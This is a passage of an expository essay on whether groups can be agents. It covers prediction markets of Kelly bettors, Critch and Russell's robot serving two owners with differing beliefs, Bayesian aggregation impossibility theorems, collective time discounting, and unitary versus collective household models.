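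For Alice, the extra term is ln 2, or 0.69. If the event happens twice in a row, she loses 0.45 in total, while the market, with prices of 0.6 and 0.667, loses 0.92. The gap is 0.47, and Alice now owns 80% of the money. The gap can't exceed 0.69 over any number of rounds, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is 4.6, or less than 0.005 per event over a thousand events. The guarantee only compares the market with its traders, so if they all forecast badly, the market may too. It also requires that nobody adds or withdraws money.

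In a simulation, the same researchers gave 100 Kelly bettors equal wealth and random credences spread evenly between 0 and 1. The traders bet 150 times on an event whose true chance was 0.5, and the price stayed very close to the proportion of rounds so far in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event had happened, the richest traders were those with credences near two thirds. The distribution of wealth matched what Bayes' rule prescribes for someone who began with no idea of the chance and then saw 10 successes in 15 trials. The theorem more or less guarantees this result, so the simulation illustrates it rather than testing it. But the simulation does show that one could predict the price without knowing much about the traders. Treating the market as a single Bayesian, one could predict a price of about 0.65 from the record of 10 out of 15 alone. By Dennett's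 predictive standard, that is a good reason to say that this market has credences.

Many real gamblers think the full Kelly stake is too risky and bet a fixed fraction of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that someone who bets a fifth of the Kelly stake behaves exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose credence is one fifth her own and four fifths the market's. The price is then an average of the bettors' credences, weighted by both wealth and confidence. In a simulation where all 100 traders bet this way, the price kept fluctuating. It depended more on recent outcomes than on old ones, much as a person's credence would if she suspected the chance was drifting.

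### Other attitudes to risk

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who don't follow the Kelly rule. They have fixed budgets unrelated to their opinions and care only about their expected winnings, so each puts her whole budget on whichever side looks favourable. Alice and Bob would then produce a price of 0.5 instead of 0.6, because equal sums buy equal numbers of contracts only if both kinds cost the same. If the event happened, Bob would lose his whole budget, and his opinion would stop affecting the price after a single observation. Bayes' rule would reduce the weight on his opinion by much less.

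In Manski's model, the price equals the share of traders whose credence is above it. His example is a contract that paid out if Saddam Hussein lost power by June 2003, which cost 75 cents in October 2002. The opposite contract cost 25 cents, and both sides had to hold the same number of contracts, so three quarters of the money was on Hussein losing power. Three quarters of the traders therefore had credences above 0.75, but the average credence of all traders could have been almost anything from 0.56 to 0.94. It would be near 0.56 if those above 0.75 were barely above it and the rest were sure Hussein would stay, and near 0.94 if those above were sure he would go and the rest were barely below 0.75.

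Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, call this a worst case. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was the likelier winner. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated the average credence that would fit both figures under seven attitudes to risk and three assumptions about how opinions were spread. The results ranged from 0.542 to 0.586, and Manski's assumptions gave the highest. However, they expect the smallest errors when prices are near 50 cents, and they are less confident about prices close to 0 or $1, or about traders whose opinions are very far apart.

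He and Treich prove that the price equals the average credence for every distribution of opinions if and only if traders have logarithmic utility. The gap between price and average can be noticeable even when traders are moderately risk-averse. In one of their examples, three quarters of the traders have a credence of 0.1 and the rest have 0.9, so the average is 0.3, but the price is 0.272. In another, two traders have credences of 0.1 and 0.9, and one is three times as risk-averse as the other. The price is 0.25 if the trader with the lower credence is less risk-averse, and 0.75 if the trader with the higher credence is.

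Traders may also gain or lose money from the event outside the market. Suppose that everyone's credence is 0.5, everyone has logarithmic utility, and everyone will gain a sum equal to half their wealth if the event happens. He and Treich's formula then gives a price of 0.4. A dollar is worth less to these traders if the event happens, because they will already be richer, so they won't pay 50 cents for a contract that pays a dollar only in that case. Anyone who saw only the price would conclude that the traders think the event is 40% likely, although they all think it is 50% likely.

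*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called Manski's argument something of a red herring, since supporters of these markets had claimed only that prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief. This seems half right as a defence of the idea that a market has beliefs. There is no obvious reason why a market's credence should match the average trader's, just as a court's finding need not match what the average judge thinks. But a price that moves with traders' need for money partly measures what they want, and averaging differently would not turn it into a pure belief.

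### Are real prices good probabilities?

Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. People can be badly calibrated and still have beliefs, so poor calibration wouldn't show that a market has none. But it would mean that we can't read an event's probability directly from the price.

Most of the recent evidence comes from two large exchanges, Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on the two and found that events at the same price happened at different rates depending on the subject. On Kalshi, political events priced at 75 cents happened about 89% of the time, and weather events at that price about 69% of the time. Political prices stayed too close to 50 cents on both exchanges, while sports prices were nearly calibrated in the last two days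 before a result.

Even in sports, the accuracy of prices depends on timing. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were close to calibrated for most of a game but not in its last ten minutes, when hockey contracts that cost between 10 and 40 cents almost never paid out. Moshrefi suggests that people with losing bets overpaid to insure themselves, which would be a real case of prices reflecting traders' needs. The data can't rule out other explanations, such as more badly informed traders joining late in the game.

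Gamblers have long been known to overpay for unlikely winners. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this pattern in 588 million Polymarket trades. Purchases at under 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar overall, although the estimate is so uncertain that the true loss could be zero. When they gave each group of related contracts equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1 cents per dollar. These results make it hard to say that the market as a whole is biased about unlikely events.

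Despite these faults, market prices can be better forecasts than the alternatives. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that every market-based forecast of the national presidential race was more accurate than every poll-based model.

### Do related prices agree?

Credences should also be consistent. If exactly one of three candidates will win, their chances should add up to 1. The ideal market's prices are consistent because an average of consistent credences is itself consistent, and He and Treich confirm that with logarithmic utility the price equals the average credence for any number of outcomes. The market would also avoid the judges' dilemma. Suppose the three judges in the supplier's case had equal wealth, were almost certain of their answers, and bet on them by the Kelly rule. The prices would be about 0.67 for a valid agreement,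 0.67 for a breach, and 0.33 for both together. These prices are consistent, and the contradiction appears only if one rounds each to a yes or a no. List and Pettit's theorem doesn't apply to them, since it concerns yes-or-no judgments.

Real traders bet on each question separately, but arbitrage, a set of trades with a guaranteed profit, tends to keep the prices consistent. If contracts on the three candidates cost 50, 30 and 15 cents, anyone can buy all three for 95 cents and be sure of collecting $1. Such purchases tend to push the prices back towards a total of $1. A court needs a procedure that overrides some of its members' votes to stay consistent, but in a market, traders have a financial incentive to remove inconsistencies.

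How well this works is disputed. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, examined Polymarket contracts that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They found inconsistent prices at some point in 662 of 1,578 markets with several outcomes, and estimated that traders made about $40 million from inconsistencies of all kinds. But they used average prices from completed trades, and when nobody was trading a contract, they carried its last price forward for up to two and a half hours. An old price can easily be inconsistent with a new one even if nobody could trade at both.

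Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only profits they could trace to particular kinds of arbitrage and found $291,424 for the same twelve months. They left out trades that exploit a gap between the "yes" and "no" prices of one contract, which made up over $10 million of the earlier estimate. Polymarket's software treats an offer to buy "yes" at 60 cents as an offer to sell "no" at 40, so those two prices agree automatically. In a week of data from May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found only 20 mismatches, which they attributed to errors in the data feed.

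Prices for rival outcomes have no such automatic link. In order books from April and May 2026, the same team found 2,098 episodes in which a full set of outcomes was too cheap, as in the 95-cent example, and only 36 in which it was too expensive. This is probably because a trader who buys a cheap set has to wait for the result to get her dollar, whereas if the set is too expensive, she can buy the opposite contracts, convert them on Polymarket and recover her money at once. Of the 624 episodes the team timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. So the prices are consistent to the extent that someone can profit quickly from correcting them.

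Results are mixed for contracts linked only by logic. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (Cheng, Yang and Zou, 2026) compared bets on who would win a basketball game with bets on the winning margin. In 8.59 million snapshots, it found only 290 episodes that a trader could have exploited, mostly in the final minutes of play. But Moshrefi found that Kalshi's parlays, single contracts that pay only if several teams all win, cost more than the product of the separate prices, and that the excess grew with the number of games.

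Such a gap is not always a mistake. If Alice has a credence of 0.8 in each of two unrelated wins and Bob has 0.4 in each, a bet on either win costs 0.6 in an ideal market where they have equal wealth, and the product of the two prices is 0.36. But Alice's credence in both wins is 0.64 and Bob's is 0.16, so the parlay should cost the average of the two, 0.40. This effect requires the same people to be optimistic about both teams, so it seems unlikely to explain much of the gap for parlays across different games. Moshrefi's explanation, a markup on parlays, is more plausible.

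It is also unclear which exchange would be the believer. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, matched events across ten exchanges and found that prices for the same event differed by 2–4% on average. The gaps persist because traders can't cancel a bet on one exchange against a bet on another, and so have to tie up money in both until the result. Some apparent disagreements only reflect differences in the contracts' terms. For example, Kalshi's contract on New York's highest temperature uses a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's uses one at LaGuardia Airport. But where the contracts are equivalent, "the market gives it 60%" may be true of one exchange and false of another.

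### Credences without a goal

Suppose all of these faults disappeared, and a single market of Kelly bettors had consistent prices that followed Bayes' rule. It would meet List and Pettit's first condition for agency, since it would have states that represent how things are. It would still not meet the other two, which require states that motivate and a capacity to act on them. The walker with a credence of 0.6 in rain took her umbrella because she disliked getting wet. A price of 0.6 for rain doesn't lead the market to do anything. The traders act on it, each for her own reasons, and the price doesn't rank a wet day above or below a dry one. (Whether markets in ordinary goods have preferences is a separate question.)

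A goal should help to predict what a system will do when its usual route is blocked. Knowing that a company wants to buy a rival, for example, helps to predict what it will do after a regulator stops its first bid. Accuracy does not seem to be a prediction market's goal in this sense, even though money flows to the better forecasters. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that Kalshi's contracts on individual House of Representatives districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little trading, were less accurate. Nothing in the betting itself responds to such a failure by looking for better-informed traders. The company that runs the exchange might look for them, but accuracy would then be the company's goal rather than the market's.

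The market doesn't even lose money when its prices are inconsistent, because it has none of its own. The academic who traded her contracts in a circle lost $60 of her own money, but when someone buys contracts on all three candidates for 95 cents, the traders who sold them lose the other five cents. A firm that used such prices to choose its products would have both a goal and something to lose, and the market could then serve as part of the firm's beliefs.

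## A robot that serves two owners

Unlike a prediction market, which has credences but no goal of its own, a robot that two people own together needs goals to act on, even when its owners want different things. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks how a household robot should compromise between the commands of the couple who bought it, and how two nations could share a very powerful AI system instead of racing to build one each. If Alice and Bob own such a robot, is there a joint utility function for it to maximise?

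### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that there must be one if certain assumptions hold. Alice and Bob are expected utility maximisers, and so is the robot. All three agree on how likely every outcome is. The robot also respects unanimity, at least to the extent that if both owners are indifferent between two gambles, so is the robot. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

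robot's utility = a × Alice's utility + b × Bob's utility + a constant

A cake shows why. In an example from Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, each owner gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half a cake and 30 from a whole one. Let the robot's utility be 0 if nobody gets any cake, 30a if Alice gets all of it, and 30b if Bob does. How much must it value splitting the cake? Consider two gambles:

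- The robot tosses a fair coin and gives the winner the whole cake. Each owner expects 15.
- The robot splits the cake with probability 3/4 and otherwise throws it away. Each owner again expects 15.

Both owners are indifferent between these gambles, so the robot must be too. The coin toss is worth 15a + 15b to the robot. Three quarters of the value of splitting must equal this, so splitting is worth 20a + 20b, which is the weighted sum. The general proof uses a similar comparison for every outcome.

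Indifference alone allows a weight to be zero or negative, and Alice's would be negative if the robot spited her. Both weights must be positive if the robot also has to prefer an option whenever one owner prefers it and the other doesn't object. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that Harsanyi suggested a stronger condition of this kind in a footnote. The theorem still doesn't fix the size of the weights. With equal weights, the robot splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. If Alice's weight is more than twice Bob's, she gets all of it. But "equal weights" means little until someone decides how to compare a 10 on Alice's scale with a 10 on Bob's.

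Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total well-being of everyone affected (Mongin 1994). His argument is controversial, partly because the numbers that describe a person's choices between gambles may not measure how well her life goes.

The theorem supports treating the pair as an agent. The pair has a utility function in the same sense that a single person does, and it avoids Arrow's theorem because the weighted sum uses the spacing of the owners' utilities as well as their rankings. The weighted sum also makes the robot easy to predict for anyone who knows what Alice and Bob want and the ratio of their weights, although some critics find such sums too inflexible. Individualists have little to worry about, since the pair's goal consists only of the members' goals and that ratio.

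### When the owners disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumed shared credences, but Critch and Russell consider two owners whose credences differ. Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and the robot will see it before dividing it. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each owner is 90% sure of getting a utility of 30. Each therefore expects 27, which is better than the 20 they would get from splitting the cake.

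No robot with fixed weights will do this. If the weights add up to 1, its behaviour depends on Alice's weight as follows:

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | 0 | 30 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
| More than 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | 30 | 0 |
| Depends on the colour | Gives it all to whoever was right | 27 | 27 |

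At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose between them based on the colour. But Alice would still get at most half a cake, so she could not expect more than 20. At 2/3, the same is true of Bob.

Harsanyi's proof fails here because the owners no longer face the same gambles. The policy of rewarding whoever was right gives Alice a 90% chance of the cake by her credences and a 10% chance by Bob's. This is in effect a bet, and Critch and Russell compare it to one for $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither party needs the answer for anything else, but whoever is holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

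### How the weights shift

Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, by the owners' own expectations, only if the robot always picks the act with the highest value of

w(A) × P(A) × E(A) + w(B) × P(B) × E(B)

Here w(A) is Alice's initial weight, and P(A) is the probability that her initial credences gave to everything the robot has observed, given what it has done. E(A) is the utility she would expect from the act after updating her credences on those observations. The terms for Bob are defined likewise. So the robot judges each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs, and each owner's influence grows or shrinks according to how well that owner predicted what the robot saw.

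The proof starts by plotting each policy as a point whose coordinates are the utilities Alice and Bob expect from it. Because the robot can choose between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. A Pareto-optimal policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights. So before the robot observes anything, the policy maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities with fixed weights. The shift appears when we work out what the policy requires after each observation. Alice thinks a red cake is nine times as likely as Bob does, so what happens to a red cake counts nine times as much in her expected utility as in his. If the initial weights are equal and the cake is red, giving it to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 =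 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3.

So after a red cake, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Bayes' rule gives the same numbers, as it did for the transfer of wealth between Kelly bettors. If the owners have the same credences, both weights change by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Small disagreements can matter too, though more slowly. Suppose Alice thinks each cake has a 60% chance of being red and Bob thinks 40%. Each would expect only 18 from betting the whole first cake on its colour, compared with 20 from splitting it, so the robot splits it whatever its colour. If the first two cakes are both red, the ratio of the weights becomes 0.36 to 0.16, Alice's share of the total weight rises to 69%, and she gets the whole second cake. If both are green, Bob gets it, and if the colours differ, they split it. Each owner therefore expects 20.4 from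 the second cake, slightly more than the 20 from always splitting.

The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's credences before the robot starts work, and that each has already taken the other's opinion into account. This is a strong assumption, because most people who found that a sensible partner was 90% sure of the opposite would become less confident. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such an arrangement works only if the parties still uphold it once their bets are settled. With the original credences, each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, so after two red cakes Bob would have to accept a robot that gives Alice 81 times his weight.

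A robot with shifting weights can be described as one agent. In the proof, it behaves exactly like a single expected utility maximiser that believes someone tossed a coin before it was switched on. It believes that if the coin landed heads, the world works as Alice thinks and only her utility counts, and if it landed tails, the world works as Bob thinks and only his counts. This description predicts in advance what the robot will do with a cake of either colour, which by Dennett's predictive standard is a good reason to treat the robot as an agent. But neither owner believes in the coin, and the robot has no single credence about the colour of the next cake that it uses for both of them.

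Keeping the weights fixed would not make the robot more like a single agent. Before seeing the cake, a robot with equal fixed weights would choose the bet, because it judges each owner's prospects by that owner's credences and 27 + 27 is more than 20 + 20. Once it saw that the cake was red, it would prefer to split the cake. It would therefore abandon its plan on learning the colour, even though it had known it would learn the colour.

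### One set of beliefs for the pair

A more obvious way to turn Alice and Bob into one agent is to average their credences, average their utilities, and have the robot maximise expected utility using those averages. Its credence that the cake is red would be 0.5. At that credence, the bet has an expected utility of only 15 for each owner, so the robot would split the cake, although both owners want it to bet.

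No other way of averaging avoids this. A robot that cares only about who gets how much cake, and can already see the colour, has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. To carry out the bet, it would have to weight Alice at least twice as heavily as Bob when the cake is red, and Bob at least twice as heavily as Alice when it is green. A single utility function of this kind can't do both.

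Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved a general version. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. Under these conditions, one member must be a dictator over the group's beliefs, meaning that the group always adopts that member's credences. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, dropped the assumption that the group combines beliefs and values separately, and required only that it maximise expected utility and prefer whatever all its members prefer. If the members' beliefs and values differ enough, some member is still a dictator, over either the group's beliefs or its values. If the group must also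 adopt any member's preference when no other member has the opposite one, the requirements cannot all be met.

A robot that served only Alice would satisfy the weaker condition, since Alice prefers whatever both owners prefer. But it would be Alice's agent, not the pair's. Loosening the standard of rationality for the group does not help much either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves that the conflict persists for a wider class of group preferences that was designed to accommodate the members' beliefs more flexibly.

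So if Alice and Bob disagree about both facts and values, the robot can't in general be an orthodox agent with one set of beliefs, follow every unanimous preference, and serve both of them at the same time. Critch and Russell give up the single set of beliefs, while others would rather give up the requirement to follow every unanimous preference.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so the duel's expected utility for each is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and both prefer it to not fighting. They agree to the duel only because they differ both in whom they want to win and in whom they expect to win. If they assigned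 the same probabilities to the result, at least one of them would back down. The average of their utilities for the duel is −2, whoever wins.

Gilboa and colleagues call this unanimity spurious, a term they took from Mongin. They argue that a society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, though they don't claim that the duel shouldn't take place. They therefore require society to share its members' unanimous preference only when the members also agree on the probability of everything the options depend on. Society's utilities must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its credences must be a weighted sum of their credences. To see how a rule about preferences can constrain credences, suppose every member thinks an event is 50% likely. They are all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize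 if it doesn't. Society must be indifferent too, so its credence must also be 50%.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a peacetime example. A bridge could link a poor country to a richer, rapidly modernising neighbour. Some of the country's people hope that the neighbour's goods and habits will sweep away their backward way of life, and they expect the bridge to make this happen. The rest treasure the old ways and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that an outside body should not fund the bridge on the ground that everyone wants it, because a bare preference is not a reason, and the two groups have opposite reasons for wanting it.

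The cake bet fails the same test. Alice gains from it only if the chance of a red cake is more than 2/3, and Bob only if it is less than 1/3, so no single credence would lead both to accept. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) propose discounting unanimous preferences that no shared belief could support. They regard trade based on different tastes as harmless, because tastes can't be mistaken, whereas trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is wrong.

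The owners could reply that the robot works for them and shouldn't judge them. If it refused their bet, they might each prefer to buy their own robot, the outcome Critch worries about for nations. This seems a good argument about how a shared robot should behave, at least when only cake is at stake. It gives less support to the idea that the pair is one agent, since a single agent has nobody to bet against. A pair that wants to settle bets through its robot looks more like two parties to a contract, while the robot that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule would produce, with its credence of 0.5 and its half cakes, resembles a third party with its own views.

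### Can the pair learn like one agent?

That third party can still misjudge the evidence by averaging the owners' credences. Mongin imagines an urn of mostly black balls with a few white ones. Suppose one ball in ten is white. Alice and Bob each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back, and someone asks how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If Alice drew a white ball, the total is even only if Bob did too, so her credence is 0.1. If Bob also drew a white ball, he gives the same answer. Their average credence is 0.1, but anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white and that the total is certainly even. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), by the economist Franz Dietrich, raises a related objection to Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's rule, which is that people may agree about a probability for conflicting reasons. Alice and Bob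 can both solve the urn problem if they tell each other their credences. This is one reason it matters that Critch and Russell assume the owners have already compared opinions.

Dietrich asks whether a group can be an orthodox rational agent, and he also requires it to revise its credences by Bayes' rule. In his version of the duel, the first gentleman is as before, but the second is so reckless that he assigns a utility of 0 to dying. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The second man would win in the last two cases. The first man's credences in these possibilities, in order, are 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second's are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. Their averages are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4.

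Now both men learn that there is no better weapon. By Bayes' rule, a group with the averaged credences should raise its credence that the first man is stronger from 0.5 to 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. But if each man updates separately, their credences become 0.94 and 0.5, which average only 0.72. If the averaged utilities are 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does, the duel's expected utility is 0.08 at a credence of 0.83 and −0.19 at 0.72. So the group should now favour the duel, but averaging the men's updated credences leaves it opposed.

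Dietrich proves that the group can avoid this by taking the arithmetic average of utilities and the geometric average of credences. For two people with equal weights, the geometric average means multiplying their credences in each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. It then makes no difference whether the group averages before or after updating. In the example, the group's credence that the first man is stronger rises from 0.51 to 0.80 either way, and the duel's expected utility ends up at 0.01, so it is barely worth fighting. Dietrich also proves that no other kind of rule works if small changes in the members' attitudes must never cause jumps in the group's, and the group must be indifferent whenever members with identical credences all are. So a group can be an orthodox agent that learns, though it will sometimes reject what all its members want,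 as this one rejects the duel before the news about the weapon.

The group can also make the order irrelevant by changing the weights on its members' credences. Dietrich's theorem excludes this method because his rules use only the members' current attitudes. Before the two men learned the new fact, the first gave it a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3. If the group shifts their weights in that proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25, the ordinary average of their new credences is 0.83, as Bayes' rule requires. The prediction market shifted the weights by moving money. To use this method, the group has to keep track of how well each member predicted, as well as what the members think now.

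### Owners who differ in patience

Even owners who agree about every fact can have trouble acting as one if one of them is more patient. Economists describe patience by a discount factor. If Alice's yearly factor is 0.5, a benefit a year away is worth half as much to her as the same benefit now, and a benefit two years away is worth a quarter. Bob's factor is 0.9, so the same delays reduce the value to 0.9 and 0.81. The robot weights the two of them equally:

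| | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Bob | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Alice discounts a benefit by half for each year of delay, and Bob discounts it by a tenth. A robot that weights their valuations equally discounts the first year by 30% and the second by only 24%, because Alice values distant benefits so little that the average increasingly reflects Bob. Suppose the pair can have a benefit of 73 in one year or 100 in two. Today the robot values these at about 51 and 53, so it plans to wait for the 100. If it applies the same equal weights a year later, it values the immediate benefit at 73 and the later one at 70, so it takes the 73.

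A dealer could exploit this as the dean exploited the academic. The robot starts with the benefit of 73, pays a small fee to exchange it for the later benefit of 100, and a year later pays another fee to switch back. Neither owner acting alone would make both trades, because Alice would always take the 73 and Bob would always wait for the 100.

In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove that weighted averages of the utilities of people with different discount factors but the same tastes always have this bias towards the present. If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a benefit t years away has a total weight of 1/(1 + t), a formula psychologists use to describe impulsive individuals. They also prove that any smooth collective utility function, not just an average, follows the preferences of a single member if it respects unanimity and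 is consistent over time, as they define it. They compare this result with Mongin's impossibility theorem, with points in time replacing possible states of the world and discount factors replacing credences.

They also ran experiments in which each subject chose payments on behalf of other people with different discount factors. Three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and less than 2% were consistent.

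Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, reply that Jackson and Yariv build an extra requirement into consistency: that the group weigh the future the same way at every date. A group can keep to its plans without meeting this requirement, but each year it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor and rescale the weights to sum to 1. After one year, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's would be 0.5 to 0.9, or 36% to 64%. The robot would then value 100 a year away at about 76, and it would wait as planned. Millner and Heal also object that the experiments asked for single choices between fixed options. A proper test would let time pass and then ask the planners again.

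The objection to the experiments seems right, and so does the distinction behind it. Millner and Heal argue for shifting weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of hers than Bertha. A planner who then weighed their futures equally again would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada, which most people would think unfair. Some evidence suggests that real households shift their weights too. According to Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues studied household spending and strongly rejected a model with a single discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights change in this way.

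However, the robot's consistency increasingly disadvantages Alice. The ratio of Bob's weight to hers grows by a factor of 1.8 each year, reaching about 357 to 1 after ten years. By then, someone who watched the robot without knowing its history would probably conclude that it belonged to Bob. If another couple with the same tastes and patience bought a robot that morning, it would treat them equally. Predicting what either robot will do next therefore requires knowing when its owners made their agreement, as well as what they want.

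## Households and economies treated as a single consumer

Economists often describe all of a country's shoppers as one consumer with one utility function. They call this imaginary consumer a representative agent and choose its tastes so that its purchases match the population's total purchases. The shoppers make no agreement about how to weigh their interests, whereas the owners of a shared robot can agree in advance how it should weigh theirs.

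Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, traces the device to the economist Alfred Marshall, who invented a "representative firm" to describe supply in an industry whose firms differed. Critics complained that it ignored important differences and could not account for growth, and economists dropped it. They returned to the idea after 1976, when Robert Lucas argued that statistical patterns in an economy may break down once a government tries to exploit them, because people will change their behaviour. On this view, a model that predicts the effects of a policy should start from people's preferences, which the policy does not change. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, report that representative agents then became standard. A model with one consumer is much easier to solve than one with millions.

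Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives another motive for treating an economy as a single consumer. Economists want their models to have only one equilibrium (a set of prices at which supply equals demand in every market), and they want prices to return to it after a disturbance. A model with one textbook consumer has both properties.

### What one consumer's purchases must look like

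Nobody can observe a utility function, but anyone who maximises one must buy things in certain patterns. Suppose the price of tea rises by a penny, and Carol gets just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. She buys less tea and three more packets of coffee a year. If coffee had gone up by a penny instead, with similar compensation, she would have bought three more packets of tea a year. Economists call this equality Slutsky symmetry, and it holds for every pair of goods.

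The reason is that the smallest sum that keeps Carol equally well off depends on all the prices. If she buys 50 packets of tea a year, a penny on the price of tea raises this sum by about 50 pence. Her tea purchases therefore equal the rate at which the sum rises with the price of tea, and the same holds for coffee. The effect of coffee's price on her tea purchases and the effect of tea's price on her coffee purchases are both second derivatives of the sum with respect to the two prices, taken in opposite orders. The order doesn't change the result, so the effects are equal.

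The condition is demanding because it has to hold for every pair of goods. A second pattern applies when the "consumer" is a couple. If they have one utility function and one budget, what they buy should depend on their total income and not on which of them receives it. Economists call this income pooling.

### Canadian singles and couples

Pollak defines the "unitary model" of the family as one in which a married couple maximises a single utility function within a single budget. Paul Samuelson suggested in 1956 that a family might do this by reaching a consensus, and Gary Becker later suggested that one dominant member's preferences might prevail. A couple that always maximised the same weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, would also behave like a single consumer.

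Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, tested the unitary model on a series of Canadian surveys of household spending. The data on people living alone were consistent with symmetry, but the data on two-person households violated both symmetry and income pooling. The comparison makes the result more convincing, since we would expect wrongly chosen demand equations to make the single people fail the symmetry test too, although a smaller sample can also hide a failure.

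Browning and Chiappori then tested a weaker "collective" model, which assumes only that a couple's choices are Pareto-optimal, however the partners reach them. Such a couple still acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of two utilities, but the weights can change with prices and with who brings in the money. Suppose Alice drives to work and petrol becomes dearer. The couple will buy less petrol, and Alice may also have less say over the rest of the budget, because she now brings home less after expenses. For any good and any price, the compensated response is then

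a symmetric part + (effect of Alice's weight on purchases of the good) × (effect of the price on Alice's weight)

The second part breaks the symmetry, but only by changing purchases in fixed proportions. Suppose that each extra point of weight for Alice leads the couple to buy two more books and one less bottle of wine. Whichever price shifts her weight, the additional effect must then be a change of two books for every bottle, in opposite directions. With four or fewer categories of goods, this condition rules out nothing beyond what any budget implies, but with five or more it can fail. The Canadian couples' purchases were consistent with the condition.

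Passing is weaker evidence than failing because the collective model permits more behaviour, but some households do fail. Christopher Udry found that farming households in Burkina Faso used less labour and fertiliser on plots women controlled than on similar plots men controlled. He estimated that this reduced their output by about 6%. Those households were not even Pareto-optimal, because they could have moved some fertiliser to the women's plots and shared the larger harvest.

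A Canadian couple in the collective model resembles the robot whose weights shift. One can still predict the couple's purchases from what each partner wants, but one needs to know what affects each partner's influence as well as the household budget. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, mention an objection of principle, that the unitary model is not entirely faithful to methodological individualism, but the Canadian results are a better reason to prefer models with two decision-makers.

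### A payment that moved from fathers to mothers

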